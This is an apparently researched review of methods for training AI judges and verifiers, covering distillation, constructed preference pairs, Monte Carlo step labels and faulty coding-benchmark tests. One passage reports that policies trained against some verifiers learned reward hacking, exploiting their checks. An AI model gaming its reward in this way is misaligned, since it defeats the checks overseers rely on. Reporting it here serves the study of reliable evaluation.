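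The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning alone, which they list as an open question, so it's unknown how much GPT-5.5's explanations helped. Some fine-tuning probably did help, because the original model accepted nearly every failed trajectory. Its eight judgments of a failure would usually all have been wrong, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. After fine-tuning, the model's verdicts varied, and GRPO could learn from the differences. But fine-tuning on a few hundred explanations, or on the verdicts alone, might have produced that variation just as well.

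The researchers also haven't yet compared the verifier with GPT-5.5 or other frontier models, used it to choose among attempts, or used it as a reward. All the trajectories came from one coding model running in one agent framework, so the accuracy figures may not hold for other agents.

### Passing the teacher

*VeriCUA* compares a student more directly with its teacher, Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. On OSWorld, the student, a 4-billion-parameter judge, initially agreed with the official checks 73.7% of the time. Imitating Kimi-K2.6's verifications raised this to 79.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 82.0%. Kimi-K2.6 itself reached 75.9% in the same setup, or 77.1% with a few examples in its prompt.

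The student had therefore passed its teacher before reinforcement learning began, most likely because it had imitated only the teacher's successful work. Training on OSWorld tasks also helped, since the teacher had only a prompt. Even a 1-billion-parameter judge rose from 52.3% to 77.1% after both stages. It also scored higher than Kimi-K2.6, by only a few points, on mobile and web tasks, which it hadn't trained on.

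The same training order works for judging general answers. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and Zhou (2026) used a small amount of curated data to teach a judge to reason about its verdicts, then improved that reasoning with reinforcement learning. Without extra human labels, their judge did better than both ordinary classifiers and other judges that write out their reasoning.

A developer can also combine the sources by keeping a Monte Carlo step label only when a strong model agrees with it, or by following distillation with reinforcement learning on the teacher's scores where no test exists.

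### Pairs with a known better answer

Without a stronger model to learn from or a task they can check, developers can still get labels by making one answer worse on purpose. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the question. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. A model answers, then writes a similar question, perhaps about a cotton shirt, and answers that as well. The second answer may be clear and correct for the shirt, but its advice to use a washing machine doesn't help with a carpet. The developer can therefore label the first answer as better without asking anybody to compare the two.

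The researchers took 20,582 instructions that called for reasoning from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, wrote two answers to each, one of them intended to be better. A judge model then compared each pair 15 times, giving its reasons. The researchers picked one judgment at random from those that chose the answer intended to be better, and dropped the pair if there were none. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the chosen judgments, used the resulting model as the next judge, and repeated the process, starting each round of training from the original Llama weights.

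The main test was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% in the first round and to 88.3% by the fifth. GPT-4 scored 84.3%. The same procedure with human preference labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 87.0%.

In the first round, which produced about two-thirds of the gain, Llama learned from judgments written by Mixtral, a model that was not clearly stronger. The name "self-taught" therefore overstates Llama's independence in that round. When Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments, one round reached 81.4%. This shows that a model can improve its judging without outside help, although Llama improved more with Mixtral's help.

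How the worse answer was produced also mattered. Asking a model for a bad answer to the original question gave 80.7% after one round, about three points less than using a good answer to a changed question. Deliberately bad answers are probably too easy to spot, while with a good answer to the wrong question, the judge has to check the answer closely against the instruction.

### J1

Fine-tuning on chosen judgments uses the known label only as a filter. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. The team built 17,000 pairs from WildChat by changing the question and added 5,000 from competition math problems, where the worse answer was one that did not match the known solution. J1 therefore learned partly from answer checks. For both kinds of pair, the judge wrote out its reasoning and a verdict, and received a reward of 1 for choosing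 the better answer.

To reduce position bias, the researchers put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and added a reward that the judge earned only if it was right in both orders. A judge that always chooses the first answer gets half of the ordinary reward but none of the added one. This reduced the bias, but in a test where one answer was right and the other wrong, the best J1 model still changed its verdict on 17% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

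Whitehouse and colleagues also trained J1 to score one answer at a time, although their data contained no scores. The judge scored the two answers in each pair separately and earned a reward if the better one got the higher score. This judge can't have position bias because it scores each answer alone, but it gave both answers the same score in more than 10% of pairs. Training one model on both single answers and pairs worked better than training a separate model for each.

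The best version started from Qwen3-32B and raised its accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers from 66.5% to 76.8%. Averaged over five benchmarks, it scored 80.8, compared with 77.3 for the original model, 78.4 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 77.4 for OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning also seems to make better use of the training pairs than direct preference optimization. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge trained with reinforcement learning reached 72.9% on right and wrong answers, compared with 70.2% for an earlier judge trained on the same data with direct preference optimization.

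J1 bears on the question that SWE-Critix left open, because it applied reinforcement learning to off-the-shelf models without first training them to imitate a teacher's explanations. A model that already judges reasonably well therefore does not need those explanations. Whitehouse and colleagues also compared J1 with versions of Llama trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. The 70-billion-parameter J1 averaged 75.0 over the five benchmarks, and the distilled model averaged 67.4. But the distilled model was trained on general reasoning, so one trained on R1's judgments might have done better.

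### What constructed labels rest on

This kind of label relies on the assumptions that changing the question changed what counts as a good answer, and that the model answered the original question well. The first assumption is sometimes false. In a training example from *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers do the same calculation and reach 35%. The judge found no errors in either, but chose the first because "percentage difference" was a more specific term than "percentage calculation". Training on such examples teaches a model to invent differences between equivalent answers.

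Keeping only the judgments that agree with the label does little to remove pairs whose label is wrong. Suppose the judge correctly disagrees with a wrong label nine times out of ten. The chance that at least one of 15 judgments agrees with it is still 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If one does, the pair enters the training data with the judge's argument for the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning can make such an error worse. If one of five judgments agrees with a wrong label, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the mistaken judgment gets an advantage of +2 and each correct one gets −0.5. Training therefore most strongly reinforces a mistake that the judge rarely made. A few wrong labels may do little harm if they err in different ways, but the judge will learn any error that recurs.

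The pairs also cover a narrow range of faults. If a model has learned something false, it may repeat the claim in both answers, and the label gives no information about that error. Most constructed pairs test whether an answer addresses the right question, which probably explains why the self-taught judge improved unevenly. Its accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Many pairs in that category, like the training pairs, compare a good answer with an answer to a slightly different instruction. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although all the training instructions called for reasoning.

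Training on checked answers seems to help a judge more with assessing correctness. After one round, a judge trained on pairs from GSM8K, where the worse solution had the wrong answer, scored 83.0% on the reasoning questions, compared with 81.6% for a judge trained on the constructed WildChat pairs. The GSM8K judge did worse overall, so its advantage was limited to the kind of task it was trained on.

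Constructed pairs are a weaker guide to what people prefer. Five rounds of self-teaching raised agreement with people on MT-Bench only from 77.8% to 78.9%, though accuracy on HelpSteer2's human labels rose more, from 65.5% to 71.0%. Similarly, the averages that Whitehouse and colleagues report for J1 imply that their two larger judges gained less than one percentage point on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, but 7 to 10 points on telling right answers from wrong ones.

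The self-taught judge also kept a position bias. It was right on 91.1% of RewardBench pairs when the better answer came second, but 85.5% when that answer came first. The researchers had randomized the order of the answers in training and balanced the two verdicts. This removes any reason to learn a position bias but doesn't penalize one the model already has.

### Learning from a written reason

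When people compare two answers, they usually know which consideration decided their choice, and some datasets record it. Reinforcement learning on verdicts does not use this information. If a judge praises a story's originality and chooses the wrong answer, training penalizes every token of its judgment equally, including the parts that were right.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, directly used people's reasons for preferring one answer to another. Their data were pairs of answers that people had compared, each with one or two sentences explaining the choice. The judge first writes a judgment without seeing the explanation. A copy of the same model, which differs only in being given the explanation, then acts as the teacher. It goes through the judgment and assigns probabilities to the possible tokens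 at each point. Training moves the judge's probabilities toward the copy's.

For a judgment of *T* tokens, the loss is

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ KL(*P*(· | *s*ₜ) ‖ *P*(· | *s*ₜ, *z*))

where *s*ₜ is everything the judge has read and written before token *t*, and *z* is the person's explanation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the judge's distribution over the next token is from the copy's, and is zero when they match. No part of this loss rewards the verdict separately. The right verdict enters through the explanation, which favors one of the answers.

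In one example, the judge was listing criteria for a story and gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83. The person's explanation had stressed verifiable details, so the copy shifted probability toward words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". The names of criteria made up 0.4% of the tokens in a sample of judgments but accounted for 11% of the loss. A disproportionate share of the training signal therefore fell on the choice of what to assess, which verdict rewards can influence only indirectly.

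#### Choosing which tokens to learn from

Training on every token worked less well than training on a selection. To choose the tokens, Hong and colleagues measured how much the explanation reduced the model's uncertainty:

Δ*H*ₜ = *H*(*P*(· | *s*ₜ)) − *H*(*P*(· | *s*ₜ, *z*))

where *H* is entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out. If the judge is evenly divided among four criteria, its entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the copy gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, its entropy is about 0.17, and Δ*H* is 1.22. Hong and colleagues suspected that a high value like this teaches the judge to memorize a particular word. A negative value means that the explanation made the model consider more alternatives, which they thought would teach it more about the underlying idea. They therefore dropped the 70% of tokens with the highest values in each judgment and trained on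 the rest.

They compared both versions with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that rewarded correct verdicts on the same pairs. The table gives accuracy for judges based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chat results come from the RM-Bench benchmark, and those for the other categories come from RewardBench 2.

| Category | Reward for the verdict | Explanations, all tokens | Explanations, selected tokens |
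|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus on the question | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Math | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The explanations added 2 to 9 percentage points across this model and a smaller one on the first three categories, which Hong and colleagues call subjective. The larger judge's scores fell on RewardBench 2's math and safety questions. This is roughly what one would expect, since in math the criterion is obvious and applying it is the hard part, so an explanation of what mattered adds little to the verdict.

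At this size, the explanations improved the overall average only when the researchers selected which tokens to train on. Dropping 70% of the tokens at random gave 79.6%, so the choice of tokens mattered, not just their number. The memorization account is less certain. Judges trained on selected tokens used a wider range of criteria, which fits the account but doesn't establish that this made them more accurate.

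The judges were also useful for choosing answers. GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, wrote eight responses to each creative writing prompt, and each judge picked one of the eight through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference responses. The responses picked by the judge trained on selected tokens won 63.2% of these comparisons, and those picked by the judge trained on verdicts won 55.6%. These win rates reflect Claude's preferences as well as the quality of the writing.

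Hong and colleagues also replaced the human explanations with scoring rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each pair. The rubrics were nearly eight times as long, but the smaller judge averaged 77.7% with them, compared with 79.0% with the human explanations. The explanations may have worked better because they named only the deciding point, while the rubrics also listed many things that made no difference. Vague explanations would presumably help much less. The researchers haven't tested the method on models that reason at length before answering.

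The explanation can also come from an environment. Earlier work on self-distillation gave the copy this kind of feedback, so a coding verifier could probably learn from a failed test's error message in the same way. The error message would provide both a verdict and a reason, without the need for a stronger model.

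## Does a successful outcome show that the work was right?

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. An answer key or a test suite checks the result of an attempt, so a developer who trains an evaluator on that result is assuming that a good result means good work.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Monte Carlo estimation labels a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from it. The label measures the chance of success, which depends on the model that continues the solution, rather than whether the step is correct, which does not. For example, a weak model may reach the right answer only one time in fifty from a sound opening to an Olympiad problem.

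Zhang and colleagues call a model that judges whether a step is correct a process reward model, and one that estimates how likely a partial solution is to reach the right answer a value model. A value model is useful in a search, for example to pick the most promising of ten half-finished solutions to continue. Someone who wants to rely on the reasoning, or find the mistake in it, needs to know which steps are correct, which is what a process reward model is meant to judge.

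On hard problems, a right answer often comes from flawed work. ProcessBench contains 241 sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems and another 259 that reach the right answer despite an error. Assuming that the sound solutions all end in the right answer, 52% of the solutions with right answers contain an error. For the much easier GSM8K problems, only seven solutions reach the right answer despite an error.

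### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how much this matters for training. They labeled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation with eight completions per step and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and judge every step. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels, and a third verifier on 264,000 solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's public dataset of human step labels.

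The table gives each verifier's F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest, and its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven math benchmarks.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| 72B model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
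| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The Monte Carlo verifier was the best of the three on GSM8K and by far the worst on the two hardest sets. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 41% of the sound solutions, while the verifier trained on the 72B model's verdicts passed 97%. One would expect this from a verifier that has learned to predict success, because even a sound solution to an Olympiad problem looks unpromising halfway through.

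The first two rows give the cleaner comparison because only the labels differ. The human labels were for different solutions, all to MATH problems, so their 10-point lead over the 72B model's labels may partly reflect the choice of solutions. Even so, the model trained on human labels did best on the hardest sets, which those labels didn't cover, with less than a third of the data.

### Why best-of-8 gave the opposite order

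Best-of-8 scores a verifier only on whether the solution it selects has the right final answer. When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, a verifier gets no credit for detecting the flaw and marking the solution down. It can score worse than a verifier that misses the flaw if it selects a tidier solution with a wrong answer instead.

Verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels miss many faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested several verifiers on the 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind. One trained on Math-Shepherd's public Monte Carlo data located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on human labels. They also found that four public verifiers, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these verifiers behaved much like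 verifiers trained to judge only the answer.

The comparison may have understated the Monte Carlo verifier's advantage because Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. Multiplying makes sense when each score is the probability that one step is correct. A Monte Carlo verifier's score is instead a predicted chance of success, which already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying counts those steps repeatedly. When the researchers used only the last step's score, verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better solutions than before, while those trained on the other labels chose worse ones.

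But the reversal is small. The three best-of-8 results span one percentage point, and about 70% of the gap between first and last comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, repeated with three random seeds, in which some verifiers' scores on Minerva Math had a standard deviation of about two points. None of Zhang and colleagues' three verifiers beat a majority vote, which reached 66.2%. The ProcessBench differences are much larger and deserve more weight, unless the user cares only about the final answer.

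### Keeping the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then tried consensus filtering, keeping only the solutions on which Monte Carlo estimation and the 72B model agreed on the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A verifier trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all of the 72B model's labels.

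This shows that the discarded data was of little use, but it is a weak argument for Monte Carlo estimation. Filtering requires both sets of labels for every solution, and the 72B model's labels alone gave about the same result.

The evidence for filtering is stronger at a larger scale. The team filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter verifier. This verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72B model that had judged its training data scored 61.2. It also reached 67.6% on best-of-8, finally beating the majority vote. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from filtering and how much from the additional data, because there was no verifier trained at that scale on the 72B model's labels alone to compare it with.

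Agreement between two sources is most informative when they make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Monte Carlo estimation may therefore be a better check on a teacher than a second teacher, even if the second teacher is more accurate.

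### Correcting the Monte Carlo labels

Later researchers replied that the problem was how developers used Monte Carlo labels. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo labels often placed the first error too early on problems that the completer rarely solved, and tended to place it too late on problems that a strong completer usually solved.

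Their correction uses the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which they call its self-confidence. If *c* is the success rate from a step and *SC* is the success rate from the start, the corrected label is

*ĉ* = min(*c*/*SC*, 1)

Suppose the completer solves the earlier problem about packs of pens 75% of the time. The correct second step, with a success rate of 0.625, gets a label of 0.83, and the wrong third step, with a success rate of 0.125, gets 0.17. SCAN uses these soft labels only near the first step from which every completion failed, because the true error is usually close to that step. Steps before that range get a hard label of 1.

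Ding and colleagues also saved computation by running completions only on solutions with wrong answers. If the model usually solved a problem, they added its solutions with right answers to the training data without checking the steps, since few of those contained errors. Their verifier scored 56.8 on ProcessBench when trained on 101,000 examples labeled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 59.1 when trained on 197,000 examples from three small models. The verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5. On best-of-8, the verifier trained on the larger set reached 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for the one trained on human labels and 68.7% for a majority vote.

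SCAN's lead over human labels came from easier problems. Its larger verifier was 12.7 points ahead on GSM8K but 4.8 points behind on OlympiadBench, where it accepted only 48% of sound solutions. Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo verifier had the same weakness. The way SCAN selects training data may contribute to it, because the selection leaves few examples of sound work on problems that the completer usually gets wrong.

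*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses the problem of judging a step from a small number of completions. It proposes training on the count of successes out of the total, so that one success in eight is treated as uncertain evidence of the step's chance of success rather than as a measured probability of 0.125. This accounts for chance variation, but the training target is still expected success rather than whether the step is correct.

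*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a correction for lucky recoveries. A 7-billion-parameter judge checks whether the model revised the step in question later in each successful completion. If it did, the completion no longer counts as a success for that step. In the pens example, the one completion that recalculated the discount would not count, so the wrong step would get a label of 0.

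This raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. The researchers then had the verifier rescore its own training data and replaced any label that differed from its score by more than a threshold, which they lowered each round. After three rounds, the ProcessBench score reached 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, though a majority vote already gave 75.8%. So a verifier can get better at detecting errors and at selecting answers at the same time.

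One example asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. A verifier trained on the original labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final verifier gave it 35.8.

The same researchers compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in a part of PRM800K and found that between 61% and 67% matched, depending on the completer. A general model with 32 billion parameters did no better as a completer than a math model with 1.5 billion. The true accuracy of the Monte Carlo labels may be higher, because some of the human labels are also wrong (about 20%, according to an estimate cited by Gupta and Joshi). If the mistakes in the two sets of labels were independent, Monte Carlo labels would be right about 68% to 78% of the time.

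### Step verifiers without step labels

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, discarded the Monte Carlo labels and kept only the answer check. Their verifier gives each step *t* a probability *p*ₜ that the solution has gone wrong by then. Training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution,

*p̂* = Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / Σ exp(*p*ⱼ/α)

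and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong. The weights favor the steps that look worst. If four steps have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, their plain average is 0.5, but *p̂* is 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. Simply taking the highest probability didn't work, because the verifier learned to judge the last step and ignore the rest.

On Math-Shepherd's data, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, SCAN's correction scored 29.1, and the original Monte Carlo labels scored 27.8. SCAN's small gain over the original labels suggests that much of its earlier success came from how its developers produced and chose their solutions.

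In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues took human-labeled solutions from PRM800K and reduced the step labels to one per solution, recording whether it contained any error. A verifier trained on these labels nearly matched one trained on every step label. A single label per solution can apparently teach a verifier to find the faulty step, provided the label records whether the work was sound. The answer check passes flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such cases violate their method's main assumption.

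Gadetsky and colleagues also used no answer checks. They wrote a plus sign after each step presumed correct and a minus sign after the presumed first error, then measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after the three steps of a solution. The probability that step three is the first error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, and the probability of no error is about 0.22. They scored several solutions together in one prompt, so that the signs on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones, and used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to make choices that scored highly.

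The four ProcessBench scores were 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8, from the easiest set to the hardest. The same 14-billion-parameter model scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when it judged each solution separately. On best-of-8, the new verifier reached 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical one trained on human labels. A small Qwen math model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks when the new verifier supplied its training reward, and 43.2% when the reward came from answer checks. With a larger math model, the verifier trained on human labels led to reward hacking within 50 training steps and the unsupervised one did not, although a general Qwen model eventually exploited both.

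This result suggests that a verifier can learn to find errors without an answer key or a stronger teacher. It doesn't support outcome labels in particular, because the training signal came from a model's own judgments. The verifier's average of 48.4 is still well below the 56.5 of one trained on human labels, even though it had twice as many parameters.

### Tests that reject good patches

For code, the outcome label depends on the tests. Each task in SWE-bench Verified uses tests from the change that originally fixed the issue, written to check that one fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

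Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In one of these, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the issue, so a working patch that names the function differently fails at once. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single missing root in a SymPy function, but its tests also cover two other issues that the original change had fixed. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

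These percentages apply to tasks that were difficult for a strong model, and faulty tests can make a task difficult. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the easier tasks, which nobody has checked for faults, may include more. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Narrow tests are even less reliable when a model has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled that version 4.1 of Django, a web framework, had added a parameter called `edit_only`. The tests required this parameter, but the issue didn't explicitly ask for it. A verifier trained on such test results would learn to favor patches that resemble the original fix over equally good ones that don't.

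### Tests that pass bad patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. They used language models to write extra tests and to invent plausible wrong patches that the existing tests missed. Thirty agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. With the extra tests added, 2,184 of those patches (19.8%) failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

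One Django task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a numeric password. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in another Django task, where the tests check a function that escapes special characters but not the code that relies on it to make links.

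Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 15.7%, but apparently only for the few tasks whose tests Yu and colleagues had strengthened, since the stronger tests lowered leading agents' scores by only about one point. The 15.7% figure could be too high if some of the added tests reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that depended on one particular fix, but Gupta and Joshi cite a different project in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective.

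### How false passes change the labels

The share of passing patches that are wrong depends on the agent as well as the tests. Let *s* be the share of attempts that are truly right, *f* the share of wrong attempts that pass and *r* the share of right attempts that fail. Then the share of passing attempts that are wrong is

(1 − *s*)*f* / [(1 − *s*)*f* + *s*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose the tests give the wrong result for 10% of each kind of attempt, so that *f* and *r* are both 0.1. The table shows the results for 1,000 attempts.

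| Attempts truly right | Attempts that pass | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of failures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 580 | 7% | 14% |
| 300 | 340 | 21% | 5% |
| 100 | 180 | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 116 | 84% | 0.2% |

If an agent solves 10% of its tasks and the tests are right 90% of the time, half of the labels that mark a success are wrong. If the developer then trains on equal numbers of passes and failures, as Pan and colleagues did for SWE-Gym's verifier, the overall share of wrong labels rises from 10% to about 26%.

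Yu and colleagues' counts suggest that *f* can be much higher than 10%. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were truly wrong, 6,143 attempts were wrong in total, and 36% of the wrong attempts passed. Strong agents' mistakes are probably subtler than weak agents', so this rate wouldn't apply to an agent that solves only a tenth of its tasks.

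If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a wrong attempt gets a positive label 10% of the time and a right one 90% of the time, so a verifier with enough data would still rank right attempts above wrong ones. But if patches that don't convert a password when they should always pass, the verifier can't learn from the labels that this is a mistake.

### The teacher's errors

The teacher in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also made many mistakes. On ProcessBench, it located the first error in 63% of the faulty GSM8K solutions but only 37% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones, and it passed 91% to 97% of the error-free solutions. Its labels were therefore too lenient, especially on hard problems. The verifier trained on its judgments of 860,000 solutions was even more lenient, finding 22% of the Omni-MATH errors.

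A better teacher would have changed the comparison. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, located between 75% and 89% of the errors on the four sets and accepted at least 92% of the error-free solutions. Teachers have improved a great deal since then, which helps developers who use their verdicts. A better completer improves Monte Carlo labels less reliably, because it also reaches the right answer after more mistakes.

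Models still often judge difficult work too leniently. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on solutions to frontier math problems and found that weaker verifiers marked almost every step correct, while GPT-5 did best overall. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models on finding planted flaws in reasoning about images. All six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the most trouble detecting missing steps. A judge can check what is written against the question, but it has to work out what should have been there to notice an omission.

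Judges also differ in strictness. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that frontier models sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting a requirement and sometimes added requirements that the rubric didn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to overlook missing steps in some agent tasks but was strict about facts and formatting in research reports. A developer who distills a judge from one model also gets that model's mix of these errors.

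Where a simple answer check is possible, it makes fewer errors than a language model, and it tends to err by rejecting right answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

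### Which errors do more harm

The evidence on this comes mostly from training policies directly on faulty rewards. Gupta and Joshi summarize Rad's experiments on code, which flipped test results at random while holding 1 − *f* − *r* at 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. But in another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests for short Python programs raised the reward during training by 8.4 points and left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged. So random false passes seem somewhat worse than random false rejections, but false passes from real tests may be harmless if the policy can't learn to produce them.

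Neither experiment compares a teacher's errors with a test suite's, or trains an evaluator on the faulty labels. To do both, researchers would need several thousand attempts at tasks of varied difficulty, which experts had marked right or wrong. They could then label the same attempts with the original tests and with a teacher's verdicts, and train the same base model separately on each of the three sets of labels. They could make two more sets by adding random errors to the experts' labels, one at the tests' rates of false passes and false rejections and the other at the teacher's.

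Comparing each source with its random counterpart would show how much harm comes from the pattern of its errors rather than their number. Adjusting the two sources to the same error rates would then show which pattern is worse. The researchers would have to test every verifier on expert-labeled attempts from a different model. They would need to test both finding faults and choosing among attempts, since Zhang and colleagues' results show that the two tests can give different rankings. They would also have to repeat the comparison at several success rates, because a test suite that does little damage when an agent solves 60% of its tasks can make half of the positive labels wrong when an agent solves 10%.

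## What a distilled evaluator inherits and what it loses

A judge that matches its teacher's verdicts may have learned to judge, or it may only have learned which features go with high scores in one kind of data. Either judge would do well on a test built like the training set. The first fine-tuned judges got most of their good results on such tests, so researchers have since tested them on data that other people made.

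### Four judges on one another's tests

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus each other's tests, with only small changes to the prompts. In three of the tests, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the table shows how often each judge matched the label. In Prometheus's test, the judge scores a single answer, so that column gives correlations with the labels.

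| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus again beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test, but when it had to compare two answers from JudgeLM's test, it matched only 24.6% of the labels. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and counted the higher-scoring answer as its choice, it matched 54.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from the unfamiliar format.

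They conclude that each judge works well only on the kind of task it trained on. The table supports this when the task format changes. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which trained only on pairs, reached correlations of about 0.4 on Prometheus's test. Auto-J, which trained on both pairs and single answers, reached 0.61, close to GPT-3.5. The judges did better on new data in a familiar format. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat both of them there, though it is nearly twice their size.

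All four evaluators were trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench, whose questions have follow-ups, their accuracy was between 49% and 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

### Pairs built to mislead

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder test called LLMBar. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Expert annotators agreed on the label 94% of the time. A hundred pairs come from existing collections. In the other 319, the wrong answer tends to look better, for instance because its tone is more engaging.

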